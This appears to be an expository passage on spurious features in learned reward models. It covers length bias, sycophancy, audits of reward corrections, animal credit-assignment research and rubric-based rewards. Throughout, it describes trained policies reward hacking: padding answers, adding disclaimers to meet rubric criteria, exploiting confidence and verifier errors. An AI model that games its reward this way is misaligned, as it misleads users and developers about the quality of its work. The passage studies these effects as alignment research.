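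Other ways of controlling length may have fewer side effects. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested a method called group relative reward rescaling on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the new method, the average length was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This result is evidence against the idea that controlling length must make answers worse, though a benchmark score alone would not show whether overconfidence rose.

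#### Sycophancy

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. This may be because disagreeing politely takes more words. When the researchers asked the models separately for a verdict, they found no reliable link between the verdict and length.

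In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to user pressure. A correlation between two features in existing responses therefore shows where substitution might occur, but does not establish that it will. The two tests also measured different kinds of sycophancy.

### Why no audit can separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish among success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed responses and any combination of such measures. It holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited response.

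The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one audit distribution, and changes only the reference policy from which training starts. Call the three features in it length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, and the reward model adds up all three. The features are uncorrelated on the audit distribution, so the correction removes length and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. With β = 1, four reference policies give four outcomes (the proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1):

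| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The table gives correlations under the reference policy. Rewarding length had raised or lowered the other features in proportion to these correlations, and removing that reward undoes the shifts. An auditor sees the same responses and scores in all four cases, so any test must give the same result for all four.

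In the third row, average confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, so the policy exploits confidence less than before the correction. This is still substitution, because the definition includes changes in either direction. The theorem would hold even if only increases counted, since with a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the same proof would work.

The theorem shows that an audit can fail, but not how often. It applies only when the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's responses. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, developers can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because it then depends on very few samples.

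A second problem remains even if the reference policy never changes. A correction can alter the size of the scores, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure, and so change the effective strength of the KL penalty. In one example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing a feature raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2 because the feature had been partly cancelling the others. Optimisation then becomes stronger, as if the developers had lowered β by about 21%. The researchers therefore propose rescaling the corrected reward to its original size before comparing policies.

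### Testing the policy's own responses

Developers can distinguish the outcomes if they measure the true reward and all the relevant spurious features on responses from both policies. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, but the proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The result also applies to policies trained with DPO, including those whose developers changed the loss or the data instead of correcting a separate reward.

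They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two reference policies from different model families. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness and reward scale.

Measuring the true reward is the hard part. For tasks without an automatic check, developers would need new human judgements of the optimised policy's responses, and those judgements may have their own biases.

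The classification also depends on which features are measured. A policy that has started to invent sources can still pass every test on length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their method can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

Their use of averages can also hide changes. A policy that becomes overconfident on half of its answers and equally underconfident on the other half has the same average confidence as before. They also don't count a shift in a feature that carries some real information about quality, so they may miss cases of substitution. For example, if length itself makes answers slightly more useful, a correction for confidence that led to much longer answers would not count as substitution.

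Some failures may be predictable before training. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with learned visual rewards. The reward models separated successes from failures, and the robots succeeded more often as training went on, but they also acted on the wrong object more often. Most of the initial policy's failures made little progress and scored low. Handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher than the episodes it competed with, so optimisation made it more common. The scores of the initial policy's failures were enough to predict where this would happen. Developers might be able to check a corrected reward for language tasks in the same way, by taking confident wrong answers and hedged right ones from the policy they plan to train and comparing their scores.

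### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success by their definition:

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work did not report the necessary changes in other features | 12 |
| No measurement of how the policy's true reward changed | 13 |

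Two of the five are in the first group because of new tests by Lamparth and colleagues, not because of their original results. Many of the corrections target length, but no work in the survey measured the confidence of the resulting policy.

The twelve works in the second group found a real improvement despite the missing measurements, and that may be all a developer needs even if another feature also changed. But a new bias can grow unnoticed if developers correct one feature after another and measure only the current target. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods for editing a trained reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance.

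The new tests covered two published corrections, five reward models and best-of-N selection. After one of the corrections, Huang and colleagues' correction for length, the four newer reward models penalised longer answers to the same prompt on general instructions. In three of those four, the correlation between length and reward was larger in magnitude than before. On school mathematics, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

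Length-adjusted win rates for the selected answers fell in two cases and rose in two others, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, null-space projection, made the selected answers worse for one of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other spurious features in these tests, so either substitution or overcorrection could explain the cases that got worse.

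## Whether links between cues and reward should be built in

Animals face much the same problem as a reward model. Many things happen before a reward or a punishment, and the animal has to work out which to credit. In psychology, a cue is anything an animal can perceive and learn from. Before the 1960s, many psychologists assumed that animals learn about all cues and consequences by the same general laws. Experiments on rats then suggested that evolution had built in links between certain kinds of cue and certain kinds of consequence.

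### Taste, light and noise

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with each lick. They then made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and shocked the feet of others. Later, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill strongly avoided the taste but not the light and noise. The shocked rats did the reverse.

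Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, shows how this reversal counts against two other explanations. If rats simply noticed tastes more easily, both groups would have learned mainly about the taste. If illness were simply a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more. The rats also encountered both cues in the same way, by licking the spout.

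Several journals rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) recalled in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*. His group then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, while illness made them avoid pellets with a certain taste.

### Preparedness

In 1970, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution prepares animals to learn some associations between events, leaves them unprepared for others, and makes some especially hard to learn. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, illustrated this idea, known as preparedness, with his own experience. He began vomiting about six hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. From then on the sauce tasted foul to him, but the steak and the plates did not become unpleasant.

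Seligman found out that a stomach flu was going around and concluded that the sauce had not made him ill, but he still disliked it 13 years later. His preparedness had led him to link the illness to a plausible but wrong cause after a single experience.

A built-in link is useful if the cue has been reliable over many generations. Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued that the laws of learning are adapted to particular problems, so the laws that govern feeding need not govern other behaviour. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Prepared Learning* describes a 2014 experiment that let such links evolve in fruit flies. Female flies encountered bitter quinine together with a colour or an odour before choosing where to lay their eggs. Over 40 generations, the flies came to follow whichever cue had more reliably indicated where eggs would survive.

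### Other explanations for the rats' behaviour

The 1966 experiment had no control groups, so it left open whether the rats had learned a link at all. A shock might make rats wary of any light or noise, and illness might make them wary of any unusual taste, an effect psychologists call sensitisation. According to Domjan, he and Van Miller found this effect in 1981. Rats that had just received a shock avoided unfamiliar lights and noises, and rats that lithium had made ill avoided an unfamiliar taste. But the effect was gone five minutes after the shock and six hours after the lithium.

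Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which sensitisation could not explain the result. Each rat experienced one cue, either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either lithium or a shock. The next day it received the other punishment without any cue, so every punished rat had experienced both. Four days later the researchers tested its reaction to the original cue:

| Cue | Followed by lithium | Followed by shock |
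|---|---|---|
| Saccharin taste | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

Another objection was that adult rats could have learned the pattern from experience, since tastes often come before stomach trouble, while sights and sounds more often come before pain to the skin. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard surface in place of light and noise. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and shock did the reverse. Experience in the womb might still contribute, but Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible.

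The pups learned to avoid the taste only if they received lithium immediately after it, whereas adult rats can learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later. The ability to connect taste with illness is therefore separate from the ability to connect events across a long delay. Reward models likewise have to determine both which feature and which step to credit.

The evidence for these links is good but narrow. Domjan counted fewer than a dozen papers on the effect, and he wrote or co-wrote five of the main ones.

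### How cues compete for credit

An animal's history also affects which cue gets the credit. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for this, which has the same form as the training steps of a simple linear model. Each cue $i$ has an associative strength $V_i$, and after each trial it changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

$\lambda$ is the strength the consequence can support, and the sum covers all cues present on that trial. The bracket is the prediction error, the part of the consequence that the cues did not predict. $\alpha_i$ reflects how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ depends on the consequence. Because the cues share one prediction error, credit given to one leaves less for the others.

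Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha\beta$ is 0.2 for both a tone and a light. One animal hears the tone before a shock ten times, then experiences the tone and light together before a shock another ten times. A second animal has only the ten trials with both cues:

| Training | Strength of the tone | Strength of the light |
|---|---|---|
| Tone alone, then both | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both from the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |

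Two animals saw a light before a shock equally often, but one learned almost nothing about the light. That animal already predicted 89% of the shock when the light was introduced, so little error remained for the light to explain. Psychologists call this blocking.

The same can happen to a reward model if developers train it in stages. Suppose its early comparisons teach it to score longer answers three points higher, and in later comparisons the preferred answer is both longer and more accurate. From length alone, the model already gives the preferred answer a 95% probability of being chosen. The first training step on the later comparisons therefore gives accuracy only about a tenth of the credit it would receive in an untrained model. Blocking is weaker than under the Rescorla-Wagner rule because the Bradley-Terry loss always leaves some error, so accuracy can keep gaining credit slowly.

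Neither blocking nor the rule in its standard form can explain the rats' selective learning. Under the rule, two cues that start with zero strength and always appear together gain strength in proportion to their values of $\alpha$, whatever the consequence. If the taste gets ten times as much credit as the light after illness, it must also get ten times as much after shock. The rule could produce the reversal only if $\alpha$ depended on the pairing of cue and consequence, with a high value for taste and illness and a low one for light and illness. Building in a link would then mean setting these learning rates in advance.

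### Prior knowledge in human learning

People also use prior knowledge to decide what caused what. In a preregistered experiment, 100 people tried to build a target robot by choosing two parts for a "builder" robot. Each chosen part produced one part of the finished robot, but the two finished parts appeared together, so participants could easily credit one chosen part with a result the other had caused.

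In one version of the task, parts produced parts of the same kind, so heads produced heads and arms produced arms. In the other, they produced parts of a different kind. When the kinds matched, the real causes had more influence on people's choices relative to the coincidental ones. The researchers call this a semantic bias, because it comes from knowledge of what things mean. They found no evidence that the bias helped people predict the results of new combinations, but suggest that the task may have been too simple to show a benefit.

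People can also adopt a constraint from an instruction, as Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*. Twenty participants chose between shapes to win gift cards. In some blocks of trials, each outcome resulted from their latest choice, and in others from the choice before it. Told which rule applied, participants mostly credited the right choice, though less precisely when another choice came between it and the outcome. They could switch rules between blocks, unlike Seligman, whose aversion persisted even after he knew he had blamed the wrong cause.

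### Four kinds of constraint on a reward model

Developers can also set limits, before a reward model learns from comparisons, on which features can gain credit or how much. There are four main places to put such a limit. The table uses length as an example:

| Kind of constraint | What developers fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting inputs | What information the reward model receives | Score a fixed-length summary of the answer |
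| Restricting architecture | How features can affect the score | Let length add at most half a point |
| Enforcing invariance | Which changes must not affect the score | Give an answer and a padded copy the same score |
| Fixing criteria | What earns reward | Give a point for each required fact |

The simplest way to stop a reward model from crediting a cue is to remove that cue from its input. This helped with the robot arm that spun because its reward model credited joint speed. It is much harder with text. A reward model that reads the whole answer can infer its length without being given a word count, and showing it a summary instead may leave out the details that made the answer good.

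The architecture can limit how much credit a feature gets without removing it entirely. If length can add at most half a point, it can never outweigh a one-point advantage in accuracy, however long the answer is. But someone has to decide how large the limit should be.

Invariance is a stricter requirement than zero correlation. Requiring a reward model to give a padded copy the same score as the original avoids the overcorrection that correlation penalties can cause, but it requires pairs of responses that differ only in padding.

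A constraint can also be soft, so that evidence can overturn it. Take the earlier linear example, in which the chosen answer always leads by 1 on quality and by 3 on length. Suppose that training finds the smallest value of $w_q^2 + c\,w_l^2$ that gives a particular score gap. Length then receives a share of $9/(9+c)$ of the credit:

| Penalty on length, $c$ | Length's share of the credit |
|---|---|
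| 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 100 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

With $c = 100$, the reward model gives most of the credit to quality but can still learn to credit length if people later choose the longer of two equally good answers. An unlimited penalty prevents this whatever people choose.

### The case for built-in constraints

The main argument for constraints is that comparisons often cannot show which feature deserves the credit. Lamparth and colleagues note that identifying the features that cause people's preferences requires assumptions that preference data cannot supply, and a constraint is one way to supply them.

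A learner without the constraint is still biased toward crediting some features over others. The bias may come from the units of measurement, the order of training or the pretrained base model, and nobody may have chosen these deliberately. Developers who leave the constraint out accept whatever bias results.

A good constraint also reduces the amount of data a learner needs. The rats learned from a single experience of illness, which matters when another could be fatal. Adding an input that indicated a scratch helped the Itch Scratching robot more than extra comparisons did, but the researchers could supply it only because they had written the task's true reward and knew what counted as a scratch. Developers rarely know this much about what makes a good essay or legal memo.

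### The case against them

To constrain a feature, developers have to know that it matters. They might think of length or flattery, but probably not of three spaces between words, which raised one reward model's scores for answers about politics. A reward model with a strict limit on length can still give too much credit to a feature that its developers didn't think of.

Features such as lists and agreement with the user can also be useful in some contexts and misleading in others. A fixed rule about either would therefore sometimes be wrong, and writing a rule that covered every context would take nearly as much knowledge as the reward model is supposed to learn.

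Even length, a well-studied feature, is hard to classify, because extra words may add information or only padding. Lamparth and colleagues point out that separating these effects requires stronger evidence, such as experiments that change one of them or reliable labels of the true reward. *One Bias After Another* cites work by Hu and colleagues (2025) that likewise divides the preference for length into a response's desirability and its information density. Constraining the word count affects both, which may be one reason attempts to remove length bias have so often overcorrected.

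Wrong constraints are also hard to correct from experience. If developers mistakenly remove an input or forbid a feature from gaining credit, more training data cannot correct the mistake. Seligman's dislike of béarnaise sauce similarly persisted after he learned that the sauce had not made him ill. Soft constraints reduce this risk, but the data must contain enough evidence to overcome them.

#### Broad learning and varied data

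Many machine learning researchers would rather rely on general learning methods and more varied data. Richard Sutton made the best-known case for this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly outperformed those that build in human knowledge.

The cube and grammar experiments described earlier give this view some support. A reward model trained on more varied tasks relied less on colour, and language models learned a rule despite a misleading cue when the rule was easier to extract from their pretrained representations. Better pretraining might therefore have part of the effect of a constraint without anyone having to specify the feature.

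But varied data also depends on human choices. Someone chose to include both red and blue cubes, and a dataset can vary many features yet leave length correlated with quality. Developers need less exact knowledge to add variety than to build in a constraint, because they can vary colour without deciding how much credit it deserves. They still have to think of varying colour, or collect data so broadly that colour varies by chance.

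### What evolution could specify in advance

Even if evolution built in the rats' link between taste and illness, developers may not be able to build in a link between reward and honesty. Alex Turner gives a reason in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). It is hard to find the part of a trained neural network that represents a learned concept, such as "tree", and it is similarly hard for the genome to specify where a learned concept will be in the brain. The concept of death, for example, probably doesn't form in a predictable place, so the genome cannot contain instructions to connect that place to fear. Turner concludes that evolution could not have hard-coded many human values and biases directly.

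His post is related to earlier work by Steve Byrnes, who argues that social instincts are hard to explain because of the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how an innate mechanism can be about something the brain has yet to learn to represent. A comment on *The heritability of human values* roughly estimates that the brain's hard-coded reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. On this view, evolution provides a fairly small set of innate rewards, and people learn most of their particular desires.

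The findings on rats are compatible with Turner's argument. The genome can help determine the positions of the nerves that carry signals from the tongue and the gut, so a link between those signals doesn't require a learned concept. Turner also rules out only direct hard-coding, so innate rewards could still lead most people to learn similar values.

One reply to Turner is that the genome could identify a concept by examples. It might encode something like a few compressed pictures of trees, and later strengthen whichever neurons respond to them most. Developers can do this whether or not evolution does, since null-space projection also works from examples. However, that method succeeded for hedging but failed for sycophancy.

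Developers can therefore constrain a measurable feature such as length fairly easily. But the qualities they most want to reward, such as accuracy or good judgement, are learned concepts that they cannot locate as reliably. With rubrics, developers try to avoid this problem by describing the concepts in words and relying on a language model to recognise them.

### Testing rubrics as a constraint

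A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that they carry:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The rubric never mentions length, so it may seem that length can't increase the reward.

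Longer answers can still get more reward. In an invented example, a medical rubric has three criteria that each require a particular fact and carry a weight of 3. A fourth, with a weight of 1, requires the answer to contain no errors. A short, accurate answer with one of the facts scores 0.4, while a long answer with all three facts and a serious error scores 0.9. Adding material gives a policy more chances to meet criteria, and a mistake lowers its score only slightly.

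In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from real rubrics for 500 prompts and found a similar imbalance. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%.

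#### Mistakes by the verifier

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. They used three leading language models from different companies as judges to check the results. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three judges rejected.

With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made similar kinds of errors. A verifier might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that addressed the right topic without making the required claim.

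A better verifier thus prevented most of these errors. It also produced a policy that scored higher on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 with the strong verifier. With the weak one, it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277.

#### Length and completeness

On the medical questions, answers from the policy trained with the strong verifier grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers for 85.8% of the prompts. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the original model's for 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

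| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, longer ones met more of the criteria about content (correlation 0.525). For criteria about correctness and absence, the correlation with length was almost exactly zero. Safety disclaimers were an easy gain, as the share of their criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, more than for any other kind.

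These results don't establish that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the longer answers. Length and the number of criteria met both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. They leave to future work a direct test, which would train policies on rubrics with different balances and compare answer lengths.

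The judges working without a rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer, so some of the disagreement may reflect two different sets of criteria. No people compared the complete answers, so it is uncertain how many patients or doctors would have preferred the shorter ones.

As answers met more of the content criteria, they contained more incorrect claims because the policy made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were incorrect did not change. The extra mistakes could still harm a reader who acts on them, but the fall in factual correctness doesn't mean that training on the rubric made the policy careless.

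#### Evidence that rubrics need not reward length

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that all six of its judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But two language models whose answers ran to about 520 and 230 characters had almost the same average scores (0.868 and 0.875). The paper concludes that the judges rewarded complete answers, and that longer answers to a given question tended to be more complete.

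This is good evidence that the judges did not reward length itself, but the writers had not trained against the rubric. A policy optimised against it can learn to add whatever makes an answer meet more criteria. If those additions usually take extra words, its answers will get longer even though length alone earns no reward.

The outcome also depends on the rubrics and training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a model for health questions with rubric-based rewards, and its average answer fell from 683 tokens to 364, compared with 425 when people wrote the rubrics. The paper warns that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts, such as repetitive or formulaic text.

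In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a length penalty in the reward kept answers at a stable length. Without it, they grew until training became unstable. Under ordinary GRPO, without the rubric, answers shrank to almost nothing. Because the rubric encouraged longer answers, the reward needed a second built-in constraint to control their length.

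#### Where the criteria come from

Rubrics may also bring back the ambiguity of comparisons if a model learns to write them from human preferences. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a rubric writer this way. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if it ranks two answers as a person did, and −1 if it doesn't. The shortest successful rubric gets 1.1 if the successful rubrics average at least five criteria.

If people chose an answer that was both more accurate and more detailed, a rubric that asks for detail is rewarded as much as one that asks for accuracy. But criteria written in words are much easier to inspect than the weights of an ordinary reward model, because a developer who reads "gives a detailed explanation" can ask whether detail is what matters.

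Developers can repair this by giving more weight to avoiding errors, but too much weight can favor answers that say little. In the invented medical rubric, suppose each of the three required facts has a weight of 1 and the absence of errors has a weight of 7. The answer "See a doctor" contains no errors and none of the required facts, and it scores 0.7. An answer with all three facts and one error scores 0.3. Developers still have to decide how many useful facts are worth the risk of a mistake, and the right balance may differ between a question about sunburn and one about chest pain.
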